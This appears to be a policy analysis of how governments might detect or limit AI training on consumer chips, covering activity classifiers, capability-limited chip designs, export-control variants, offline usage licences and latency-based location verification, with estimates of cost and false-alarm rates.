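A list of prohibited programs would disturb ordinary users much less. Antivirus software already works partly this way, and so does Windows when it blocks drivers with known security holes. But a trivial change to a program can evade a list of hashes. Recognising patterns of activity is more robust, and Nvidia has tried it. In 2021 it began selling graphics cards that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed, so that more cards would go to gamers. Within weeks it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model, and by mid-2022 mining software could get around the limit on most cards. Ethereum mining was also much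 easier to detect than AI training, because it was a single, fixed algorithm.

Counting reveals the least about the owner, but it is also the least developed option, even for accelerators. A universal counter would need to include integer operations as well as FLOP. Donaghy and colleagues did their model's main multiplications in 8-bit integers, which a counter limited to floating-point arithmetic would miss.

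Setting the threshold is harder. In the previous section's 10^26 FLOP run, spread over 1.2 million gaming cards for 100 days, each card contributes about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Someone who plays games for five hours a day at half the card's top speed uses about 9 × 10^19 FLOP in the same period, so a threshold low enough to catch the run would also catch keen gamers. Counting only the matrix multiplications typical of AI would help, but many games now use the same matrix circuits to sharpen their images.

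To find a run spread over many devices, the verifier would have to know which devices worked on the same job. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) worry that groups of about 5,000 accelerators could combine for a banned run, and conclude that even fairly small data centres might need monitoring. For home computers, this would mean collecting records of whom each one communicates with, so counting would lose its main advantage of revealing very little.

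### The false-alarm sum

Suppose there are 10 billion covered devices, the verifier checks each one daily, and one check in a million wrongly reports a violation. That gives

10,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10,000 false alarms a day,

or about 3.7 million a year. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 inspections per inspector per year, following them up would take about 3,650 inspectors. This is expensive but not absurd.

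Measured error rates are far above one in a million. Rahman and Tajdari's rate of 3.06% would produce 306 million false alarms a day if each device were checked once daily. If 100,000 of the devices were training a banned model and the classifier caught 99% of them, only about one alarm in 3,100 would be correct. This calculation is slightly unfair because they designed the classifier for data centres, and a regulator could set it to raise fewer alarms, though it would then miss more training. But its error rate would have to fall about 30,000-fold to reach one in a million.

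Repeating the check helps most when its errors are independent. Two independent checks that were each wrong once in a thousand times would both be wrong only once in a million. Kimpson's monitor uses repeated readings, sounding an alarm only when three out of five in a row look suspicious. But errors on ordinary devices often have a lasting cause, such as an unusual program that the owner runs every day. That program would fail the second check for the same reason it failed the first, as Kimpson's idle chip did.

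Errors in today's mass device checks are tolerable because the consequences are small. Google's Play Integrity service lets an app check whether it is running on a genuine device with a recognised version of Android, and Apple's App Attest lets a developer confirm that a request comes from a genuine copy of an app on an Apple device. If a phone fails, its owner might be unable to use a banking app. This happens to some people who have done nothing wrong, including users of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android that fails Google's stricter checks. They can complain or use another phone. A check that led to a police visit or disabled the device would need a far lower error rate.

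Random inspection avoids most of the false alarms, and it can detect the largest runs by examining relatively few devices. If 12 million laptops out of 10 billion devices took part in a run and each kept evidence of it, examining about 1,900 devices at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one participant. Even a 3.06% error rate would produce only about 58 false alarms. However, inspectors would need access to people's homes or belongings without any grounds for suspicion. Random inspection is also impractical for small runs. For the same 90% chance of finding one of the 1,700 or so graphics cards in a project the size of Pluralis's, inspectors would have to examine about 13.5 million devices.

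## Building ordinary chips that cannot do the restricted work

All the monitoring described so far requires someone to follow up alarms or inspect people's devices. A capability limit avoids this by making the chip bad at the restricted work. A regulator only needs to test samples of each design before it goes on sale. The difficulty is finding something that training a large model requires but games, video calls and web browsers don't.

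### What a designer can restrict

A designer could restrict a chip's speed at low-precision arithmetic, its memory, its links to other chips, or which chips it may connect to. The table compares Nvidia's specifications for the H100 and the RTX 5090, a gaming card.

| | H100 | RTX 5090 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit matrix arithmetic (FLOP per second) | 9.9 × 10^14 | 2.1 × 10^14 | 4.7 |
| Memory size | 80 GB | 32 GB | 2.5 |
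| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 1.79 TB/s | 1.9 |
| Fastest link to other chips, both directions | 900 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 7 |

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. It tolerates coarse rounding, so accelerators have circuits that multiply 16-bit or 8-bit numbers quickly. A manufacturer can slow these circuits in ordinary chips or leave them out. Nvidia already slows them somewhat in its gaming cards, which run at half speed when they add up 16-bit products at 32-bit precision, as training usually requires.

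**Memory.** A cap on memory size mainly affects training. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, to hold the weight, the latest correction to it and running averages of past corrections, while running a compressed model can take half a byte per parameter. A 32 GB card could therefore run a model of about 60 billion parameters but train one of only about 2 billion by itself. A cap on memory bandwidth mainly affects running models, because the chip has to read all the weights to produce each token (a word or part of one) for a single user. An RTX 5090 with a 30 GB model can therefore produce at most about 60 tokens a second for that user. In training, the chip uses each weight it reads on thousands of tokens at once, so bandwidth limits it less.

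Chips that train a model together exchange their results over the links between them. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, a 2025 survey, notes that splitting a model across chips requires more frequent exchanges than giving each chip a full copy.

Chapter 8 of *Keep The Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes chips that can connect only to other chips on a list enforced by the hardware, which caps the size of a cluster. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a similar "fixed set", in which chips exchange data quickly within a group but only slowly with anything outside it. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, so the owner would need a secure way to add replacements to the list.

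### Why links matter most

The speed of the links between chips matters most for training large models because a buyer can make up for slow arithmetic or small memory by buying more chips. Five RTX 5090s together have slightly more 16-bit matrix speed than an H100 and twice its memory. Whether they can do an H100's work depends on how fast they can exchange data.

Link speed also separates training from running models, because training moves far more data. For a group of 128 H100s, Scher and Thiergart compare 131 gigabytes per second of outside traffic during training with 85 kilobytes per second of text in and out when running a model, a ratio of about 1.5 million. Even if better training methods cut the traffic a hundredfold, training would still need about 15,000 times as much as running the model.

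*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is less optimistic about fixed sets, predicting modest near-term benefits that may shrink rapidly as distributed training improves. O'Gara and colleagues add that an attacker might need to tamper with only a few chips, which could then pass averaged updates between groups. Slow links can also hurt legitimate users whose models are too large for one group. On chips with limited bandwidth, communication can take more than 65% of the time spent processing a prompt, according to *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026).

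None of this transfers well to ordinary devices. At 85 kilobytes per second, a PC would take about half a minute to load a 2.5-megabyte web page. A regulator could instead restrict only the direct links between chips, but few consumer devices have them, and Nvidia removed them from its top gaming card in 2022. Gaming cards can still exchange data through the PC's processor, over the same connection that delivers game data. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding delay to that connection, which might deter training but could also make games stutter. A fixed list of permitted devices is no better, because phones and PCs have to communicate with strangers' machines.

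### Plan A's redesign and permits

The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a capability limit for consumer chips, to be used only if their production seemed likely to double. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a version in which governments would cap the production of ordinary chips but let manufacturers make unlimited numbers of redesigned chips that could not train AI.

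Under such a cap, a manufacturer would need a permit for each ordinary chip and could buy permits from other manufacturers. Customers would not need a licence, but they would pay more for ordinary chips, an increase the essay likens to a tax. The essay predicts that the increase would be brief because manufacturers would switch to redesigned chips. If a permit cost $50, for example, a manufacturer would save money by switching as long as engineering and lost sales cost it less than $50 a chip.

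Each permit would have to cover a fixed amount of computing power, since otherwise manufacturers could put more of it into each chip. An RTX 5090 would therefore need about 200 times as many permits as a modest phone. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) also proposes tradable permits for AI, but to encourage efficiency and make AI more accessible to academics and small companies.

The redesign would only have to make training much slower. Plan A estimates that a frontier run would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, so chips that trained ten times more slowly would raise that to 50 to 100%. But a manufacturer can't strengthen the limit in a chip it has already sold. If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell threefold a year, a tenfold slowdown would delay the training of a model with a given dangerous ability by only about two years.

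### Running and training a model use much the same arithmetic

When a model runs, each layer multiplies its input X by its weights W:

Y = XW

Training does the same multiplication and then two more. G is the error signal that comes back from the next layer, and T means that the rows and columns of a matrix have been swapped:

- GW^T gives the error signal for the previous layer.
- X^TG gives the correction to the weights.

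All three products take about the same amount of work, and a circuit that can calculate one can calculate the others. Precision used to be a clearer difference between running and training models, because models run well with 4-bit weights while training needed 16 bits or more. That difference is shrinking. Donaghy and colleagues did most of their training arithmetic in 8-bit integers, and Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model mostly in 4-bit numbers in 2025.

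Running a model for one person takes far less arithmetic than training one. Running a 30-billion-parameter model takes about 60 billion FLOP per token. At 60 tokens a second, that is 3.6 × 10^12 FLOP per second, or less than 2% of an RTX 5090's matrix speed. A chip with fast memory and slow arithmetic could therefore run a local model for one person and still be poor at training.

The owner would notice the difference with long prompts, because the chip processes many of a prompt's tokens at once and its arithmetic speed becomes the limit. A 100,000-token prompt would take an RTX 5090 about half a minute at full matrix speed, and a chip with a tenth of that speed about five minutes. The delay would annoy people using AI agents, which often read long documents and large amounts of code.

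Manufacturers are instead making ordinary computers better at running AI, because buyers want to run models at home. Since 2024, Microsoft has required PCs sold under its Copilot+ label to have an AI unit that can perform at least 40 trillion operations per second. A start-up called Ghost has raised $11 million to launch a $3,499 computer without a screen that runs AI agents continuously, according to IBTimes UK's *19-Year-Old Raises $11M to Launch Core* (2026). Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI sells access to models in data centres, thinks running models at home makes no sense, as Tangermann reported in *Sam Altman Absolutely Hates the Idea of People Running Their Own AI* (2026). If most buyers come to agree with him, a redesign will meet less resistance.

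Gaming cards are harder to redesign. Without its matrix circuits, an RTX 5090 could still do about 10^14 FLOP per second on its graphics circuits, half its 16-bit matrix speed. Removing the matrix circuits would therefore fall far short of a tenfold slowdown, and it would also disable the image sharpening that many games use. Slowing the graphics circuits as well would make it a bad gaming card.

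A more drastic option is a chip with a particular model's weights built permanently into its circuits. It could not train anything, but its owner could not install a better model. Scher and Thiergart include chips that can run models but not train them in their list of technologies whose development would have to start early.

### Chips weakened for export

The United States has been testing capability limits since October 2022, when it restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded both an arithmetic threshold and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded by slowing the links between chips without slowing their matrix arithmetic. The A800 had links of 400 gigabytes per second, down from the A100's 600, and the H800 had 400, down from the H100's 900. The slower links did not stop DeepSeek from training its v3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months, after its engineers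 set aside part of each chip to manage communication.

In October 2023 the government dropped the link criterion and relied on arithmetic speed and arithmetic speed per unit of chip area. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15% of the H100's 16-bit matrix speed but more and faster memory. It was poor at training models but very good at running them, so it is the best evidence that manufacturers could make the kind of chip Plan A needs. However, such a limit does little to address concerns about how people use already trained models, and the government itself began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025.

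Nvidia has also weakened a consumer card for China. The RTX 5090 D, launched in January 2025, had the same memory and number of graphics cores as the ordinary RTX 5090, but 29% less AI performance. A manufacturer can therefore slow a card's AI arithmetic while leaving its gaming hardware intact, though a 29% reduction is much smaller than the tenfold slowdown in the Plan A example.

A looser rule took effect in January 2026. It allows case-by-case licences for sales to China of chips below higher limits on arithmetic performance and memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 falls below these limits, with more than six times the H20's score on the government's arithmetic measure. According to the essay on Plan A, manufacturers must have a third-party laboratory confirm that their chips don't exceed the reported performance. A similar test could work for consumer chips, because it takes place before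 the sale and requires nothing on the buyer's device.

All these thresholds apply to single chips. Ansari points out that export controls depend on buyers being unable to combine many weaker chips to get the same computing power, but do nothing to verify this. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes giving manufacturers an incentive to limit how chips can be combined. A company in certain countries could import the equivalent of 200 H100s a year without an individual licence, or up to 1,700 if the chips had approved security features, such as fixed sets or restricted links.

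### Nvidia's mining limit

Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate graphics cards are the closest precedent for a consumer chip deliberately made worse at one task. Nvidia halved the cards' Ethereum mining speed to leave more of them for gamers. It introduced the limit with the RTX 3060 in February 2021 and offered miners a separate line of cards without display outputs.

When Nvidia tried to limit Ethereum mining on its gaming cards, it had the same problem as a designer who wants to prevent AI training. The speed of Ethereum mining depends mainly on memory bandwidth, which games also need, so slower memory would have hurt the gamers Nvidia was trying to help. The cards therefore ran at full speed until they detected mining. This made the limit much more like the activity classifiers in the previous section than like a missing circuit, although it reported nothing to anyone. The limit was undone within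 about fifteen months.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to try to restrict its gaming cards, because manufacturers can charge more for data-centre chips if gaming cards are a poor substitute. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who breached Nvidia's terms by connecting large numbers of gaming cards to train AI. Phone and laptop makers have no comparable reason to make their products worse at AI.

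### The owners' objection

Many people dislike computers that block what their owners want to do. One reader who responded to the essay on Plan A had built a home computer from cheap old server parts, and worried more about losing access to powerful workstations than about phones or laptops. This reader had chosen AMD graphics cards partly to avoid Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, and was especially afraid of chips redesigned so they could not train AI.

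The essay replies that Plan A's rules for consumer hardware involve no surveillance. Governments would regulate factories and tax some new chips, but they would not take away or search the computers people already own. This is a good answer to critics who called the plan a "global panopticon", because a chip that is just slow at matrix arithmetic sends no reports, and officials cannot spy through it or switch it off.

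But the reader's complaint was mostly about control, and a fixed limit does take some control away. It also applies to everyone, so a student training a small model or a biologist predicting protein shapes would have the same slow chip as someone helping with a banned training run. Governments could exempt such people by selling them unrestricted chips or by letting a licence lift the limit, but licensing would bring back the outside authority that a fixed limit avoids.

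## Usage licences and devices that are offline

A licence that lifts a chip's limits, or allows it to work at all, has to reach the chip, and many devices are rarely or never online. Researchers have a partial solution called offline licensing, in which the chip checks each licence itself using a public key stored inside it. The chip doesn't need a connection for this check, but it does need a new licence before the old one runs out.

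### How a chip uses up a licence

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple licensing scheme for AI accelerators that requires only new firmware. Each licence is a small file containing the ID number of the chip it is for, the licence's own serial number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits.

1. The owner sends the chip's number to the regulator, which decides whether to approve it.
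2. The regulator signs a licence with its private key and sends it back.
3. The chip checks the signature. It also checks that the licence is for this chip, and that its serial number is higher than any the chip has accepted before.
4. The chip records the serial number in protected memory, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip stops and looks for another stored licence. If there isn't one, it sends an error message and refuses to compute.

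Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. An accelerator running at 1.8 billion cycles per second would use that up in about six and a half days.

The licence can be sent by any route, because altering it would invalidate the signature and a copy wouldn't work on another chip. Petrie suggested that owners of chips kept off all outside networks could apply for licences by email or through a web portal, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also mentions delivery on physical media. A common type of digital signature is 64 bytes long and a text message holds 140 bytes, so a phone could receive a licence with this type of signature by text.

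If a licence instead expired on a fixed date, the chip would have to know the date. A device's clock usually depends on a battery that the owner can remove, and the owner may also be able to set the clock back or block the signal that corrects it. Counting cycles avoids this problem because a chip can't compute without them, and slowing the cycles slows the work by the same proportion. Someone could still tamper with the meter, so Petrie suggested comparing several meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if their readings differed.

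Counting cycles is a poor substitute for checking dates on devices that people use irregularly. An allowance for 30 days of continuous use would last about two years on a laptop that runs for an hour a day, provided the laptop could save the unused part when switched off. The two measures nearly agree for data-centre accelerators, which run almost constantly. A universal scheme would probably need trustworthy clocks as well. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping among the design goals for flexHEG because some rules depend on time.

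### Switching off and on again

In Petrie's 2024 design, a chip loses the rest of its current licence whenever it powers down. Saving the remainder would require memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner can't. The loss hardly matters in a data centre, but a laptop that its owner shuts down every night would use up a licence every day, however much use each licence allowed.

The record of past licences also takes up space. The safest place for it is a set of microscopic fuses that the chip can blow but nobody can restore. Petrie guessed that existing accelerators had only tens or hundreds of these to spare. At one fuse per licence, an accelerator using the example licence would need about 280 over five years, and the laptop would need about 1,800.

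*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) replaces the serial number with random numbers. Thousands of small circuits on the chip each generate one, and the regulator has to sign them all. Every circuit's allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on. The default has to be "off" because a regulator cannot reliably send a stop signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

Random numbers also make it harder to stockpile licences. Under the 2024 design, an owner who expected the regulator to stop issuing licences could save them up. Petrie proposed that the regulator issue more licences only after receiving attestation that the chip had used its earlier ones. With random numbers, the regulator can't sign a licence for a future power-on because the chip hasn't generated the numbers yet.

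The drawback of random numbers is that renewal becomes a two-way exchange. If licences used serial numbers, a regulator could send twelve monthly licences in one delivery. With random numbers, someone has to take the chip's numbers to the regulator and bring the signatures back, and do it again after every power cut. A laptop whose battery ran flat somewhere without a connection would be unusable until its owner found one. For a chip with 10,000 circuits, the signatures would take up about 640 kilobytes, which is too much for a text message but fits easily on a memory card.

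Petrie also described circuits that use a permanent counter in place of random numbers. A counter with 2,000 fuses would be enough for daily licences over five years. These circuits would suit ordinary devices better, because the regulator could predict the next number and sign licences in advance, but they would also make it possible to stockpile licences again.

Usage licensing is still at the design stage, even for accelerators. In 2024, Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could develop robust licensing firmware in about six months. In 2026, Ansari rated off-switches as still needing research and development.

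### How long a licence should last

A regulator withdraws permission by refusing to renew a device's licence, so the device keeps working until its current licence expires. If devices renew at the last moment and their expiry dates are evenly spread, the average device has half its licence term left when the regulator stops renewing. With one-year licences, about 73% of devices would have at least 100 days left, enough to finish a training run of the length assumed in earlier sections. A 30-day licence would expire before that run finished.

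A device depends more on its connection when its licence is short. Petrie recommended that accelerator licences last for days, so that operators would have time to restore contact after a network failure, by satellite or by carrying storage devices if necessary.

Website certificates, which browsers use to confirm that a site is genuine, involve a similar trade-off. Withdrawing a certificate early works poorly, so in 2025 browser makers and certificate issuers voted to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47 by 2029. Website owners can automate the renewals because their servers are nearly always online. The table shows how three licence lengths would work for devices with very different network access.

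| Device | 24 hours | 30 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre accelerator | Practical with backup connections, and allows a quick stop | Survives long network failures, but allows up to a month of unwanted training | Long enough to finish many training runs |
| Laptop | Stops during a weekend without internet | Suits most owners, but not someone on a long expedition | Rarely causes trouble |
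| Ship | Needs a working satellite link every day | Covers most ocean crossings | Crew can renew in port |
| Pacemaker | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe if the patient misses a check-up |
| Village without internet | Impractical | Someone has to bring licences every month | Someone has to visit once a year |

A thirty-day licence looks like the best compromise for laptops and many ships, but no single length works for every device. A doctor could renew a pacemaker's one-year licence at a routine appointment, but a patient who missed the appointment might die when the licence expired. Regulators would have to exempt such devices or give them licences that outlast the battery.

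Microsoft's experience with the Xbox One suggests that consumers would resist a 24-hour licence. In June 2013 the company announced that the console would have to connect once a day to play games, or once an hour when someone played their own games on another person's console. Owners who missed the check could still watch television and films. Don Mattrick, who ran the Xbox business, suggested that people without a connection could use the older Xbox 360. Many customers were furious, and Microsoft dropped the requirement less than two weeks after publishing it, five months before the console went on sale. Those customers could also have bought a PlayStation, whereas a universal scheme would leave them no unlicensed alternative, and they would complain to the government.

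According to the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, 2 billion people are still offline (ITU, 2026). Many of them own devices. In low-income countries, 57% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone, but only 32% of the population uses the internet. Lack of network coverage explains only part of why people are offline, since the ITU estimates that about 250 million people, or 3% of the world's population, live out of reach of a 3G or better network.

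Most phone owners who don't use the internet could get a short licence by text. People without any network coverage would depend on a visitor, such as a health worker. If the licences used serial numbers, the visitor could carry a year's licences for a whole village on one memory card. If they used random numbers, the visitor would have to make a round trip for every renewal and every flat battery. Some devices cannot receive a licence at all. The microcontroller in a toaster, for example, usually has no radio and no socket for a cable.

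### Ten billion renewals

Suppose there are 10 billion covered devices and each renews its licence every 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. The regulator would have to handle

10,000,000,000 / 2,592,000 ≈ 3,900 renewals a second.

This load is modest, because one modern processor core can produce tens of thousands of signatures a second. If every device had 10,000 separate circuits, as in Petrie's 2025 design, the regulator would need to make about 39 million signatures a second, which might take one or two thousand cores. Those machines would cost little compared with an AI data centre. Guarding the signing keys from theft would be much harder than providing the machines.

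Mistaken shutdowns are a bigger problem. If 0.01% of renewals fail for innocent reasons, a million devices wrongly stop working in every 30-day cycle. The table applies the same failure rate to the other licence lengths.

| Licence length | Renewals per second | Wrongful stops per year | Average time a withdrawn licence still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 116,000 | 365 million | 12 hours |
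| 30 days | 3,900 | 12 million | 15 days |
| One year | 320 | 1 million | 6 months |

The 0.01% failure rate is an assumption, and a real system's rate could easily be higher. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving data-centre chips short licences that depend on a timed radio check of each chip's location. The time limit is set so that about one honest check in 1,000 fails, ten times the rate assumed here. The scheme excludes graphics cards in people's homes.

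Renewing early prevents many wrongful stops. If a device first requests a new licence halfway through a 30-day term and then tries once a day, it has about 15 chances to renew before it stops. A brief network fault would then rarely stop the device. The remaining failures would mostly have lasting causes that retrying doesn't fix, such as a phone left in a drawer, an owner in hospital or an error in the regulator's records.

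Early renewal also protects against failures of the licensing service. If all 10 billion devices had 30-day licences and waited until the last moment to renew, a one-day outage would stop about 330 million of them. If they renewed halfway through, it would stop almost none. With 24-hour licences, the same outage could stop nearly all 10 billion. But early renewal makes control slower, because a device that always renews halfway through a 30-day term still has 15 to 30 days left on its licence when the regulator decides to withdraw permission.

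### Stop, slow down or report

If a licence lapses when it shouldn't, the harm depends on what the device does next. Petrie's designs stop the chip completely. This makes sense for an accelerator that someone may have stolen, but a phone that stopped completely couldn't call an ambulance.

Any stop should at least be reversible. In an earlier scheme, PowerCATS, a chip that failed its check lost its key and could never start again. Rajaraman and colleagues adapted the scheme so that the chip instead pauses until it next passes a check. Their regulator would flag a chip that failed at least 9 of its last 1,000 checks. If honest failures were independent, this would wrongly flag about one chip in a million per 1,000 checks. That rate is good for data centres, but across 10 billion devices it would produce 10,000 false flags.

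Slowing the whole device is of limited use. Under RAND's plan to cut an unlicensed accelerator to 1% of its normal performance, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would still have the computing power of 1,000 running normally. A phone slowed by the same proportion might be too slow to make a call.

O'Gara and colleagues note that a lapsed licence could restrict only one capability, such as memory transfers. For ordinary devices, the obvious choice is the matrix arithmetic used in AI. An unlicensed laptop would then behave like the redesigned chips in Plan A, and after a wrongful lapse its owner would lose some AI features and image processing instead of the whole machine. This seems the most sensible option for consumer devices, but it is weaker enforcement, since a top gaming card could still do 16-bit matrix arithmetic on its graphics circuits at about half its normal speed.

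Intel already sells licences that unlock part of a chip. Intel On Demand, introduced with its Xeon server processors in January 2023, lets customers pay to activate features such as circuits that speed up encryption and compression. Each activation file works on only one processor. Intel had earlier tried selling upgrades to consumers, offering a $50 card in 2010 that unlocked extra performance in a cheap desktop processor. Critics objected to paying again for hardware they had already bought, and Intel ended the programme in 2011.

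Intel's product shows that licensing individual features works technically. But a customer without a licence still has a working processor, so it is weak evidence of whether people would accept a licence that could stop the whole device.

The mildest response to a missed renewal is to let the device keep working and have the regulator record the lapse. Politicians may prefer this: a draft of the US Chip Security Act avoided mandatory kill switches, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. For accelerators, a missed renewal is useful evidence because inspectors can visit the data centre and check whether the chip is still there.

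A missed licence renewal is almost useless as a sign that someone is misusing a consumer device. If 10 billion devices last five years on average, people discard, lose or break 2 billion a year. About 160 million would therefore stop renewing in every 30-day cycle for ordinary reasons, and a laptop secretly training a model would look the same as one that had been thrown away.

### When the licensing service closes

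Devices that depend on a company's servers often stop working when the company stops supporting them. Nest, a smart-home company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, bought the maker of the $300 Revolv home-automation hub in 2014 and shut down its service in May 2016, which made the hubs useless. Spotify's Car Thing, a $90 music controller for cars, stopped working in December 2024, less than three years after it went on general sale. Insteon, another smart-home company, closed its servers without warning in April 2022, though its wall switches still worked by hand. A group of customers bought the company and restored the service within a few months.

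Microsoft had a similar problem with music licences. In April 2008 it announced that it would stop issuing keys for songs from its closed MSN Music shop at the end of August. The songs would still play on computers that already had permission, but customers would not be able to move them to new computers. After complaints, Microsoft promised to keep issuing keys until at least the end of 2011.

A government is less likely than a company to go out of business, but its offices can close temporarily. During the US government shutdown of 2018–19, certificates for dozens of federal websites expired because nobody renewed them. The shutdown in autumn 2025 lasted 43 days, longer than the term of a 30-day licence. An automated service could keep renewing existing licences during a shutdown, but it could not approve applications that needed an official's decision.

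A regulator could prepare for the permanent closure of the licensing service by depositing a final licence for each device and releasing it if the service closed. Each licence would have an allowance larger than the device could ever use. Anyone who stole these licences could unlock every device they covered. The plan would also conflict with a safeguard in *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes building a maximum allowance into the chip that no licence can exceed. That would limit the damage from a mistaken or stolen licence, but it would also prevent the regulator from permanently unlocking the device.

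## Checking where billions of devices are

A regulator could refuse to renew the licence of any device in the wrong country, but it would first have to know where the device was. A smuggler could lie about the location, and a cheap relay service can make a computer in Shanghai appear to have an internet address in Tokyo. Most proposals for AI accelerators therefore time how long a chip takes to reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies quickly must be nearby.

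### What a fast reply proves

A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and times the reply. The distance between them can be no more than

d ≤ v × (t − p) / 2

Here d is the distance, v is the signal's speed (about 200,000 km per second in optical fibre), t is the round-trip time and p is the time the chip takes to sign. The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back, so each millisecond allows 100 km. A phone that answers a landmark in Paris after 30 milliseconds could be anywhere within 3,000 km, a range that includes Moscow.

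Reply times can show that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far from one, because the owner can slow a reply by delaying it or sending it by a roundabout route. To show that a chip is outside China, a regulator therefore needs a fast reply to a landmark in a permitted country rather than a slow reply to one in Beijing.

Several landmarks can narrow the area. If two landmarks 1,000 km apart receive replies after 6 and 5 milliseconds, ignoring signing time, the chip must be within 600 km of the first and 500 km of the second. Those two circles overlap in a strip up to 100 km wide and about 460 km long, and a third landmark off to one side could shorten it.

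O'Gara and colleagues describe another approach, which uses past delays to estimate the most likely location. This can give a smaller area, but it no longer guarantees that the device is inside it, because an owner can shift the estimate by adding delays. In one set of attacks from 2010, Gill and colleagues moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

### The Japan and China case

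*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) applied the method to a smuggling case using real network delays. A Japanese company buys an accelerator, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. If the chip is in central Tokyo, the one-way delay is 4.665 milliseconds, so the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka and can't be in China. If the company has resold it to a buyer in Shanghai, the delay is 24.24 milliseconds and the limit is 4,848 km. The chip could then be in China, or in Tokyo with a bad connection, so the regulator has a reason to investigate.

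Published ping times are usually round trips. If these were round trips too, the limits would be about 467 and 2,424 km, and the conclusion would be the same.

IAPS estimated that a few dozen landmarks would be enough to check that chips were outside restricted countries, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Either amount is small compared with the value of the chips.

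The method works poorly near borders. Kaliningrad in Russia is only about 100 km from Gdańsk in Poland, so a chip would need to respond to a Polish landmark within about a millisecond to show which side it was on. IAPS also worried about dark fibre, spare cable capacity that a smuggler could lease to avoid ordinary internet delays. Dark fibre can make a chip seem closer than it is if a system estimates distance from normal traffic, but the limit in the formula still holds because the signal still travels at about 200,000 km per second.

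### How accurate the tests have been

Under good conditions, timing can locate a machine to within tens of kilometres. IAPS cited a 2023 method with a median error below 10 km where landmarks were plentiful. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), which describes a working location service focused on the United States, reports locating internet addresses to within 100 km across much of the area tested. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the accuracy for AI chips at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Timing this accurate can distinguish Tokyo from Shanghai but not San Diego from Tijuana.

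CSET also compared timing with other ways of finding smuggled chips. Its researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that the team judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timing and physical inspections passed. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. These results are modelled, and Feldgoise still wanted inspections to follow up leads from timing.

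All of this assumes the right chip is answering. If an owner extracts the private key, a decoy in Tokyo can reply while the accelerator works in Shanghai. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) tests a way to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead of keys. A program makes different parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed serves as a fingerprint. In tests on 24 Nvidia H200s, one run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

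But each run took about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who made it 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 km of distance. Tee and Happel recognise this problem and call for further security testing. They would also have to show that fingerprints stay stable as chips age and change temperature, which would be harder for a phone than for a server in a cooled data centre.

### What Nvidia's software can do

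Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence uses server readings and communication delays to judge whether accelerators are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that the software can indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia publishes the source code for the program that runs on customers' servers, and says the program only reads data and can't change server settings.

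According to Nvidia's *Inventory*, part of the tool's user guide, the operator enters a "compute zone" for each machine when installing the program. The customer's dashboard displays whatever the operator entered, so its site names are not evidence of location. The delay measurements are harder to fake, but without attestation on the H100, Nvidia has weaker evidence that a reply came from the accelerator it sold. The company says it will also keep visiting customers' sites.

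### Phones, homes and satellites

Data centres have fast, steady connections, but most devices outside them don't. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) cites research in which the last stretch of an internet connection added the equivalent of about 5 milliseconds. If the measured round trip includes that delay, the limit on how far away the device could be increases by about 500 km. Mobile networks often add tens of milliseconds, which increases the limit by thousands of kilometres.

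More landmarks wouldn't solve this, because the check could only show that a home computer was within 500 km of a landmark, even if it was next door. Placing a landmark within 100 km of every point on land outside Antarctica would take at least about 5,200 of them. A government could afford to run that many, at about $34 million a year if each cost $6,500, the top of IAPS's range for running costs.

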